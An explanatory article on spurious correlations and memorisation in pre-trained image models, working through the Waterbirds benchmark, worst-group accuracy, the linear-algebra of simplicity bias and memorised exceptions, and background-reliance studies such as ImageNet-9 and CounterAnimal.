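# Spurious correlations and memorisation in pre-trained vision models

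## Pre-trained image models, spurious cues and memorisation

A pre-trained image model is a neural network that its developers train once on a large, general collection of pictures and that others reuse for their own tasks. People who want to sort bird photographs or read chest X-rays usually adapt such a model instead of training one from scratch. The original training teaches the network a lot about how things look, but it can have two unwanted effects. The network can learn patterns that accompany an object without defining it, such as the water behind a duck, which research papers usually call spurious correlations. It can also retain details of individual training pictures, which is usually called memorisation. Both can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, a model that relies on the water still classifies most ducks correctly.

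### Pre-training

People reuse the encoder of a pre-trained model, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation. Pre-training sets the encoder's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that images with similar content get similar representations. Adaptation then fits the model to a particular task, usually with far fewer images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which pre-training on unlabelled images raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, from 94% to 98% on CIFAR-10, a small photograph dataset.

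Three kinds of pre-training are common, and they differ in where the training signal comes from. With class labels, the network learns to predict the label that people have given each photograph. The usual source is ImageNet, whose common version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. After training, the user discards the last layer, which outputs the class scores, and keeps the rest as the encoder. The choice of labels limits what this training rewards. ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, suspected that this pushes an encoder to drop the differences between signs. Their own model, trained on captions, beat the best ImageNet model in their comparison by 14.7 points on German traffic signs.

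Self-supervised learning needs no labels. A common version cuts random crops out of one photograph, flips them or alters their colours, and trains the encoder to give all of them similar representations. Some methods also push the representations of different photographs apart, but the DINO models do not. As *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) explains, a copy of the network, called the teacher, produces a target from one view of the picture, and the student network learns to match it from another view. If one crop holds a beak and another holds only pond, the encoder has to learn that beaks and ponds go together. This training therefore rewards associations between an object and its surroundings, which is the starting point of *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, 2023).

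Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an encoder of 6.7 billion weights with two large and eight small crops per image. Part of their data was a curated set of 1,689 million images, which they selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images. Another part was ImageNet without its labels, and a tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet images. The model therefore still learned from a dataset that people had collected class by class.

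Image-caption matching uses the text that already accompanies pictures on the web. CLIP, the model of Radford and colleagues, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. It has one encoder for images and one for text. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible pairings of an image with a caption, and training raises the similarity of the N true pairs while lowering it for the other N² − N. CLIP's batch size of 32,768 gives about 1.07 billion possible pairings per step. Because images and text end up in a common space, a user can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without further training, by encoding the class names and picking the one closest to each image.

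As of January 2026, *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) named SigLIP 2, a later caption-based model, as the frontier text-image encoder and credited DINOv3 with extending what self-supervised learning can do. These categories overlap, and *TIPSv2* (2026), which compares current encoders, classifies SigLIP 2 as a combined approach and CLIP as caption-based.

### Adaptation

Kumar and colleagues write an adapted model as f(x) = v·g_B(x), where g_B is the encoder with weights B, and v is the head, a final linear layer that turns the representation of image x into a score for the new task. A linear probe freezes B at its pre-trained value and fits only v. Full fine-tuning starts from the same B but trains B and v together. DINOv3 represents an image with 4,096 numbers, so a yes-or-no linear probe learns 4,096 weights and one offset, while full fine-tuning also changes the encoder's 6.7 billion weights.

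Fine-tuning usually does better than a probe on test images that resemble the new training set, but it can do worse on others. Kumar and colleagues compared the two across ten tests in 2022. On familiar kinds of image, average accuracy was 83% with a probe and 85% with fine-tuning. On shifted images, such as sketches in place of photographs, it was 66% with a probe and 59% with fine-tuning. Their explanation is that fine-tuning reshapes the representations of images like those in the new training set and changes the others much less, while the head adjusts only to the reshaped ones. Encoders have improved since then, and it is now possible to freeze them with little loss of performance. Siméoni and colleagues outperformed specialised fine-tuned systems at object detection without changing the encoder.

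Linear probes are also better than fine-tuning for examining pre-training itself. Fine-tuning adapts the representations to each new dataset and can mask what pre-training failed to learn, as Radford and colleagues point out, whereas a linear classifier is too constrained to mask much. But if the encoder represents both the bird and the water, a probe can still put its weight on the water. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this failure in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. When a pre-trained model's reliance on such a cue persists after adaptation, it is called bias transfer.

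### Waterbirds and the worst group

A spurious cue is a pattern that correlates with a label in the training data but does not define what the label names. A core feature belongs to the object or property the label names. For waterbirds, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) lists feather colour and webbed feet as core features and the water scene as the spurious cue.

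Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to control how often each kind of bird appears on each background, which is unknown in ordinary photographs. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

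A rule that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it contains water is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It is wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

A trained network is less crude than this rule but makes errors in the same places. The table shows what one classifier's average accuracy would be if new images had the same mix of groups as the training set. It weights the accuracies that *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports on 1,000 test images by the training-set group sizes from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026).

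| Group | Training images | Accuracy at test | Expected correct in the training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.6% | 3,414 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.5% | 130 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 77.0% | 43 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 98.2% | 1,038 |
| All four groups | 4,795 | 96.5% | 4,625 |

The classifier's average accuracy is 96.5% even though it misclassifies about three in ten landbirds on water, because that group makes up less than 4% of the images. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, here 70.5%. Unlike the average, it does not depend on how many images each group has. On the test images, where half the birds appear against the "wrong" background, the same classifier averages 84.7%.

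Papers do not all compute average accuracy in the same way. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, and reported 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group for a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The same network had classified every training image in all four groups correctly, so its training accuracy gave no sign of the problem. Roder and Schweighofer use the plain test average and got 93.6% and 74.9% for ordinary training of the same architecture. Because the worst-group baseline differs by about fifteen points between the two papers, methods should be compared only within one experiment. The average also does not reliably rank models. In the 2022 results of Ghosal and colleagues, two models pre-trained on the common version of ImageNet averaged 85.9% and 86.3%, but scored 44.6% and 63.5% in their worst groups.

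Models that never trained on the skewed pairs also show a gap. Roder and Schweighofer measured zero-shot CLIP's accuracy at 60.0% on average and 31.5% in the worst group. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 75.3% and 47.2% for a CLIP model with a different image encoder. Some of that shortfall may come from the labels, because "waterbird" here means a fixed list of species that a caption writer would not have in mind. Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model that Roder and Schweighofer prompted to ignore the background, scored higher, at 86.5% and 70.6%.

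A low worst-group score does not show that the network failed to learn the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got 73.8% in the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey at test time, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned the core features nearly as well as a network that trained on grey backgrounds from the start; the water was overriding them. The classifier in the table shows the converse. With the bird masked out, it still scored 90.6% and 97.3% on the two common groups, and 30.3% and 34.5% on the rare ones. (The masks came from the classifier's own preprocessing, so some scraps of bird may have survived.)

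Measuring any of this requires labelling each image for the cue as well as the class, so someone must have thought of the cue beforehand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses yes-or-no cue labels, such as whether a watermark is present, and splits continuous cues such as object size into two bins.

### Spurious for which task?

Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious, however strong it is, if it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. In photographs of birds on lakes, for example, the water is irrelevant if the aim is to identify species by their anatomy, but it is needed to sort the same photographs by habitat, for which the birds are irrelevant.

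In the first version of their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the usual Waterbirds task and trained networks to predict the background instead of the bird. These networks relied on the bird about as much as networks trained to predict the bird rely on the background. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy fell below chance on both tasks. This is a particular problem for pre-training, because whoever trains a general encoder does not know which tasks it will be used for. For example, an encoder that discarded all information about water would be useless for habitat surveys.

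*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world, where waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures. A larger and more careful collection can remove the signature correlation, but it will still show waterbirds on water more often than landbirds.

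Researchers call a model's use of such a cue "shortcut learning" or "Clever Hans behaviour", among other names. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

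### Correlation and memorisation

In the strict sense, a model has memorised something when it has retained a fact about one image, such as that a particular patch of water belongs to a photograph of a black swan. People also use the word more loosely when a model has learned a pattern that holds across many images, such as that water suggests a waterbird.

Meehan and colleagues gave a self-supervised model a crop of a training photograph that showed only water. From the model's representation of the crop, they could reconstruct a picture of a black swan, the bird in the rest of the photograph. When they used a water crop from a photograph outside the training set, the reconstruction showed a waterbird, but the wrong kind.

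Whether correctly identifying a black swan from a crop showing water is evidence of memorisation depends on how likely such a crop is to come from a picture of a black swan, across the whole range of images from which the training data was drawn. If ducks, pelicans and otters also swim in those images, that probability is low, and a model relying on correlation alone would rarely answer "black swan". If black swans were the only water animals in the collection, the probability would be high, and the same answer would be no evidence of memorisation.

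Meehan and colleagues distinguish correlation from memorisation by comparing models. They attribute an association to correlation if other models, trained on similar data without this image, would probably make it too, and to memorisation otherwise. In practice, they run the same background crop through the model being tested and a reference model trained in the same way on similar images but not on this one. They count as memorisation only what the tested model gets right beyond what the reference model gets right.

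Spurious correlations and memorisation also do different kinds of harm. Relying on a spurious correlation causes errors on new images that are unusual, such as the duck in the forest. Memorisation can expose information about the people and things in the training set. If a model ties a person's face to the place where they were photographed, it could reveal that place to anyone who has part of the picture, even if the model is highly accurate on new images.

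## Why training picks easy cues and memorises the exceptions

Spurious correlations and memorisation are different, but training can combine them. On Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the water gets 240 training images wrong. To correct these errors, the classifier can learn to use the bird instead, which also helps on new images, or it can keep using the water and memorise the exceptions. A little algebra shows which happens for a linear classifier, such as a linear probe on a frozen encoder, though deep networks are more complicated.

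### Simplicity bias

A linear classifier multiplies each input number x_k by a weight w_k and adds up the results to get w·x. If labels are y = +1 or −1, the classifier is right when the margin, y(w·x), is positive. Usually many sets of weights classify every training image correctly. Gradient descent on the standard logistic loss then moves towards one of them, the max-margin classifier, even without a penalty on large weights. This classifier has the smallest squared norm, ‖w‖² = Σ w_k², among all weights that give every image a margin of at least 1.

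Holstege and colleagues show why small weights go with features of large variance. Rotate the data to axes along which the features are uncorrelated, and let λ_k be the variance along axis k (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix). Then rescale every axis to have variance 1. To give the same scores as before, the classifier now needs the weight v_k = √λ_k × w_k on axis k, where w_k is its weight on that axis before rescaling. So v_k measures how much the axis contributes to the spread of the scores. Written in terms of v_k, the quantity that training minimises is

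‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / λ_k.

A contribution of a given size therefore needs only 1/25 as much squared weight along an axis with variance 25 as along one with variance 1. The resulting preference for high-variance axes is called simplicity bias. Holstege and colleagues call a classifier simpler if the variance of its scores is larger relative to its squared norm. An explicit penalty on the weights also favours high-variance axes, because it adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss.

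For example, suppose the core feature has size 1, the spurious cue has size 5, and both agree with the label on every training image. Classifying these images with a margin of at least 1 requires w_core + 5w_cue ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are 1/26 for the core feature and 5/26 for the cue, with a squared norm of 1/26. On a training image, the core feature contributes 1/26 of the score and the cue contributes 25/26. If the cue flips, the margin becomes 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, and the classifier is wrong. A classifier that used only the core feature would still be right, but its squared norm would be 1.

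Holstege and colleagues found this pattern in the representations of a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on Waterbirds. The variance was very uneven across directions, and an ordinary linear probe aligned with the directions that had the most variance. Equalising the variances before fitting the probe (whitening) raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. But a large-variance direction is not always spurious. On MultiNLI, a text dataset in which negation words are the spurious cue, whitening also moved the classifier to less simple features, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed.

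The bias depends on a preference for small weights, which not every fitting method has. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measured a model's reliance on a background by pairing it with an unrelated object and checking whether the output still varied with the original label. They proved that least-squares regression without a penalty does not rely on the background, on average, when there are more training images than input dimensions. Squared error then has a single best solution, which equals the true weights plus some error from noisy labels. Logistic loss has no single best solution on separable data, so the size of the weights determines which solution training reaches.

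Adding a penalty to the regression makes it rely on the background. Under the theorem's conditions, this reliance still increases as the penalty grows around the value that gives the lowest test error. Tuning the penalty for accuracy on familiar data therefore produces some reliance on the background, which helps to predict the label in that data.

Large networks can behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when they weren't. In the same paper, a two-layer network kept relying on the cue when the penalty was close to zero. To explain this, Bombari and Mondelli analysed a network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so only the second layer trains. When such a network has many more weights than training images, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a positive penalty. In one test with 2,000 training examples, the activation function tanh gave an effective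 penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the cue. An almost linear activation function lowered the effective penalty to about 0.005, and the reliance nearly disappeared.

They also tested the role of variance using CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. When they evened out the variance of the backgrounds before training, the models relied less on the backgrounds.

### Memorised exceptions

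So far the cue has agreed with the label in every training image. Now suppose there are also ten exceptions, in which the cue indicates the wrong class. If the images contain only the core feature and the cue, the classifier needs w_core + 5w_cue ≥ 1 for the ordinary images and w_core − 5w_cue ≥ 1 for the exceptions. The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the cue, so a few exceptions are enough to make the classifier ignore the cue.

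Real images also contain details that occur nowhere else, such as the exact pattern of the twigs behind a bird. Suppose each exception has a private noise coordinate of size 20, which is zero in every other image. The classifier can then keep its old weights of 1/26 and 5/26. The core feature and the cue together give each exception a margin of −24/26, so a margin of 1 requires another 50/26, which a weight of about 0.096 on the private coordinate provides. Ten such weights add about 0.092 to the squared norm, for a total of about 0.13, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses the core feature alone.

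| Classifier | Core weight | Cue weight | Weight on each private coordinate | Squared norm | Margin on a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights plus memorised exceptions | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.096 | 0.13 | −0.92 |
| Core feature alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Smallest possible weights | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.088 | 0.12 | −0.75 |

All three classifiers label every training image correctly. Only the one that uses the core feature alone correctly labels a new exception, for which none of them has memorised the noise. Memorisation leaves no training errors that learning the core feature would correct, so it removes the pressure to learn that feature.

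This changes if there are enough exceptions, because each one needs its own weight. In the smallest-norm solution with N exceptions, the cue contributes 25/(26 + N/4) of the score on an ordinary image. With more than 96 exceptions, this share is below half, and the classifier also gets new exceptions right.

The private coordinates are a mild simplification, because random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so noise spread over a whole image still gives each image a direction of its own. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with a cue of size 5 and noise of total size 20, where the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. As they added noise coordinates, ordinary training could memorise the exceptions more easily and did worse on test data without the correlation.

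*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2025) compared training with and without example-specific noise. In both cases the cue was five times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label in 90% of the training data. Without the noise, the model first learned the cue and got the ordinary examples right. The remaining errors all came from exceptions, and correcting them moved the model to the core feature, so it classified new exceptions correctly. With the noise, the model also learned the cue first, but then used the noise to fit the exceptions. Its training loss reached zero, but it failed on new exceptions.

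They also prove a version of this for linear models as the training set grows and the penalty shrinks. Without noise, the classifier comes to rely only on the core feature. With noise, it predicts whatever the cue indicates on every new example, if the cue is large enough and the noise has enough coordinates. They require the number of noise coordinates, d, to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples. That seems too weak by itself, because a linear model can't memorise many more exceptions than it has noise coordinates.

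Bayat and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation comes from combining spurious correlations with memorisation, and that the correlations alone do not always cause it. This applies only if the training data contains exceptions to the correlation. The first example above had none, and the classifier relied on the cue without memorising anything.

Memorisation can also be harmless. Bayat and colleagues trained regression models on a smooth function with noisy target values, and varied only the size of the example-specific noise in the inputs. When the input noise was small, the model learned the function and used the noise to fit the errors in the targets, so it predicted well on new inputs. When the input noise was ten times larger, the model relied on it and learned the function only partly. Without input noise, the model could fit the wrong targets only by distorting the function it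 learned, and it predicted poorly on new inputs.

### Backgrounds memorised from a single image

A model can also associate a background with an unrelated label because the two appeared together in a single training image, as with the black swan and its patch of water. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) study this by splitting each image into a core part, which determines the label, and a background that is independent of it. After training, they combine the background of training image 1 with an unrelated core part and check whether the output still varies with the label of image 1. No general correlation could cause this, so any such association is memorisation in the strict sense.

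The models have the form f(z) = φ(z)·θ. The fixed function φ turns an image z into a long list of features, and training adjusts only the weights θ. There are more features than training images, and the trained model fits every label exactly. Two quantities determine how much the model memorises.

The stability term, S₁(z) = f(z) − f₋₁(z), is the change in the output on z when image 1 is added to the training set. The reference model f₋₁ is trained on every image except image 1. Since f outputs the true label on image 1, S₁(z₁) is the reference model's error on that image. It measures how much about image 1 the model could not learn from the other images.

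The feature alignment term measures how much of this carries over to another input that shares the background:

F(z, z₁) = φ(z)·φ⊥(z₁) / ‖φ⊥(z₁)‖².

Here φ⊥(z₁) is the part of image 1's features that no weighted sum of the other training images' features can reproduce. The alignment is 1 if z is image 1 itself, and 0 if z's features do not overlap with that part.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that S₁(z) = F(z, z₁) × S₁(z₁). To fit image 1 without changing the output on any other training image, the weights have to move along φ⊥(z₁). They move in proportion to the reference model's error on image 1, and the output on z changes in proportion to z's overlap with that direction. For example, suppose image 1 has the label +1 and the reference model outputs 0.4, an error of 0.6. If the query that shares only the background has an alignment of 0.25, training on image 1 raises the output on that query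 by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

A model that generalises better therefore also memorises less, because the reference model's errors are smaller. But some error usually remains, and the alignment does not vanish either. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the alignment is positive whenever the background takes up a share α of the input, both for the network with a random first layer and for the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK approximates a wide network whose weights hardly move during training.

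Alignment depends strongly on the shape of the activation function. In the NTK model, the formula gives alignments of α² and α⁸ for two tested functions. If half the input is background, these are 0.25 and 0.004.

To test the theory, researchers put frames of random noise around handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, trained models on these images, and then tested the models on the frames alone. As the training set grew, the models became more accurate on ordinary test images and recovered fewer labels from the frames. A small convolutional network and two ResNets showed the same pattern, although the theory does not cover them. The analysis does not include backgrounds that correlate with the label, or new backgrounds that resemble a memorised one.

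### From linear models to deep networks

All these derivations assume fixed features, which is true of a linear probe but not of pre-training or full fine-tuning. They take the variances in the representation as given, so they do not explain why pre-training gives one pattern more variance than another. They also assume that every training image has a label, but self-supervised pre-training does not use labels.

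Pre-trained models also differ from the worked example in that their encoder may already represent the core feature before anyone trains a classifier on it. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues tested on grey backgrounds had started from ImageNet weights, and it did represent the bird. Memorising the exceptions may not stop such a model from representing the core feature, but it can still leave the classifier giving that feature too little weight.

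Experiments support the claim that deep networks learn easy cues first. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, they recorded the network's outputs during training for the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The outputs for the background settled much sooner than those for the bird.

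They also show that, in the NTK approximation, the network learns the cue first whenever the cue's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature, where α is the fraction of images that agree with the cue. With 95% agreement, the cue has to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature. When this condition holds, the expected loss on every exception early in training is higher than that of a coin flip, however clear the bird is.

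Evidence about memorised exceptions in deep networks is less direct. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and compared training and test accuracy in each group. Accuracy fell from 47.8% in training to 35.7% in testing for landbirds on water, and from 69.6% to 57.0% for waterbirds on land. It fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for the two common groups.

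You et al. then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the gap. For each group, they switched off the one to three channels with the largest gradients, meaning those whose weights most affect that group's loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the rare groups and by at most 2.2 points in the common ones. Test accuracy in the rare groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that these channels held information about particular training images.

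Part of this effect may have other explanations. A group at 48% accuracy probably has many images close to the decision boundary, so any disturbance will change more of its predictions than in a group at 97%. One of the rare groups also has only 56 training images, so each image counts for almost 2 points. This network never fitted most of the landbirds on water, so it had not reached the zero training loss that Bayat and colleagues describe. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every training image, so it matches that description more closely.

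The channels that You and colleagues identified were spread over several layers, including early ones. This agrees with more recent work showing that memorisation can occur at any depth, although some early studies placed it mainly in the later layers (reviewed in *FairDropout*, 2025). Retraining only the last layer may therefore leave some memorised detail in the encoder.

You et al. also tried to disrupt the memorisation by fine-tuning the network so that its representations matched those of a copy with 0.01% of its neurons switched off. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 16.9 points for the ResNet-50 and by 23.8 points for a small vision transformer. But the method also gives more weight to images that are difficult for the network, which could explain some of the gain.

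### Using memorisation to find the exceptions

A network that memorises exceptions will classify them correctly in its own training set but get similar ones wrong elsewhere. Bayat and colleagues use this in their method, memorisation-aware training. They train two networks on random halves of the training set and collect each network's predictions for the half it has not seen. A network that relies on the water will misclassify the exceptions in the other half, because it has not memorised them.

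The final model trains on all the images, with the logarithms of these held-out probabilities, after calibration, added to its class scores. Suppose the held-out probability of "waterbird" is 10% for a waterbird on land. The "waterbird" score then starts log 9, or about 2.2, behind the "landbird" score, and the final model has to make up the difference. If the held-out probability is 90% for a waterbird on water, the "waterbird" score starts 2.2 ahead, so the final model gains little by learning about the water.

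In a small logistic regression, Bayat and colleagues found that giving the exceptions more weight in the loss changed the path of training but not its end point, which was still the max-margin classifier. Shifting the scores in proportion to the size of the weights led to a different classifier.

Without any group labels, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA. CelebA is a dataset of faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. The gains on two text datasets were much smaller, at 5.1 and 0.9 points. An earlier method, which uses the same held-out networks to divide the images into groups and then trains for the worst group, scored 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. Most of the benefit on images therefore seems to come from the networks' mistakes on held-out images, regardless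 of how the final model uses them.

Fazla and Hashemi change the training set instead. They use average training loss as a proxy for memorisation because it takes little compute and earlier work showed that an image's accumulated loss bounds its memorisation score. Loss from ordinary training would mostly reflect the background, so they train two models. The first gives extra weight to the images it already classifies easily, which makes it rely on the cue even more. The second trains with the first model's log-probabilities added to its output scores, much as in memorisation-aware training, which pushes it towards the core feature. Each image gets one difficulty score from each model.

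The method starts by selecting images that are difficult for the first model, which are probably exceptions. It fills the remaining places with ordinary images, using the second score to cover a range of difficulty in the core feature. An ordinary model then trains on the selected images only. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the most difficult core features, the second score agreed closely with the score from a model trained on birds without backgrounds (cosine similarity 0.92).

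The results below use 10% of the training images. The group-balanced sample is the same size and is drawn at random using the true group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Group-balanced 10% | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
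| Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The method has a cost in average accuracy, which fell from 98.0% to 92.8% on Waterbirds.

Much of the gain probably comes from balancing the groups. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so if the method found all 240 exceptions, they would make up half of the selection. The method did about as well as the group-balanced sample on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B. It did better on MetaShift and the coloured digits, where its choice of ordinary images may have helped. However, the group-balanced result for the digits varied a lot between runs.

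Standard methods for selecting training images were less reliable. One common score, EL2N, measures the size of a model's prediction errors. Keeping the 10% of images with the highest scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, where most of the difficult images are exceptions, but only 35.2% on MetaShift. Keeping the lowest-scoring images gave 39.9% on Waterbirds, because those are mainly images whose background matches the label.

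## Reliance on the background behind the object

Waterbirds has a single background cue, which its creators deliberately built in. To find out which backgrounds a model has learned to rely on from ordinary photographs, researchers either cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto new backgrounds, or collect real photographs of the same kind of object in different places.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used cutting and pasting. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, including dog, insect and vehicle, and kept 450 test images of each. They then made several versions of these images:

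- the object alone on black
- the background alone, with the object blacked out or covered by a strip of the surrounding scene
- the object on a background from another image of the same class, such as a dog on another dog's lawn
- the object on a background from a random class

The background gap is a model's accuracy on images with same-class backgrounds minus its accuracy on images with random backgrounds. In both cases the object is pasted onto a new background, so the gap excludes most of the accuracy lost to pasting itself. The table compares two ResNet-50s, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and one trained on just the nine broad classes.

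| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-class background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Random background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background alone (covered by a strip) | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Other architectures gave gaps of 6 to 14 points after ImageNet training and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the ImageNet models depend less on backgrounds. The last row of the table supports this. The gap is weaker evidence because the two networks do about equally well on random backgrounds, so the ImageNet network's smaller gap comes from doing worse on same-class backgrounds. The paper did not determine the cause of the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes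 hardly changed it.

The table also shows why the same-class version is necessary. The ImageNet network loses 13.9 points when an object moves to another background of its own class, and only 6.0 more when the background comes from a random class. Comparing the original images directly with random backgrounds would have blamed the change of class for all 19.9 points. (Some of the 13.9 may still be due to the background, since another dog's lawn is not the dog's own.)

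Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so a correct guess from a background crop does not by itself show that a model remembers the photograph. Part of this accuracy may come from the box covering the object. A network trained only on objects still classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, probably because the size of the box hints at what the object is.

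Xiao and colleagues also estimated that ordinary networks need the background to classify about 35% of images. This figure counts images that a network classifies correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background, so it includes errors caused by pasting or by a misleading new background. They also searched many backgrounds for the worst one for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found a background that made the network answer with the background's class, and a single insect background did this to 52% of the objects that were not insects. These worst-case results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

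### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, avoided the problem of pasting by using real animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each animal against each background. Photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate formed that animal's "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate formed the "hard" group. They kept only the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5 points between the two groups. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

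For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. The table gives averages for some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested. The ViT models are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches.

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, LAION-400M data (chose the groups) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
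| ViT-B/32 | CLIP, OpenAI data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, filtered web data | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, filtered web data | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model had a gap, so the hard backgrounds are difficult for more than just the model used to select them. The ImageNet models generally had smaller gaps, even when they were about as accurate as the CLIP models on the easy photographs.

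This result does not show that CLIP models rely more on backgrounds in general, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which backgrounds counted as hard. All the models also had to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which is the task the ImageNet models had trained on. Wang and colleagues chose a CLIP model deliberately, because earlier tests had targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models and may have made CLIP look too robust. *From What to How* (2025) found the opposite ranking with a different test. It measured how well models separate images of a class from distractors that share a spurious cue with it, and CLIP models did better than linear classifiers.

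Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear model, that training on captions does not protect against spurious cues if the background signal is strong enough and almost always agrees with the caption. They then fine-tuned CLIP models on pictures in which each object usually had its own background colour. Fine-tuning with captions made them no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning with labels, even when the captions named the colour.

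Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that the background may explain little of the gap between easy and hard photographs. For example, flamingos are in water in the easy photographs and against the sky in the hard ones, so their poses differ too. To find the cause of each error, they divided the image into regions, blocked a CLIP model from using each region in turn, and measured how much the score of its chosen class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly in the background.

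By this measure, the background caused 6.2% of errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so errors caused by the background rose from about 2.0% to 3.4% of photographs. This 1.4-point rise accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. About 60% of all errors were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

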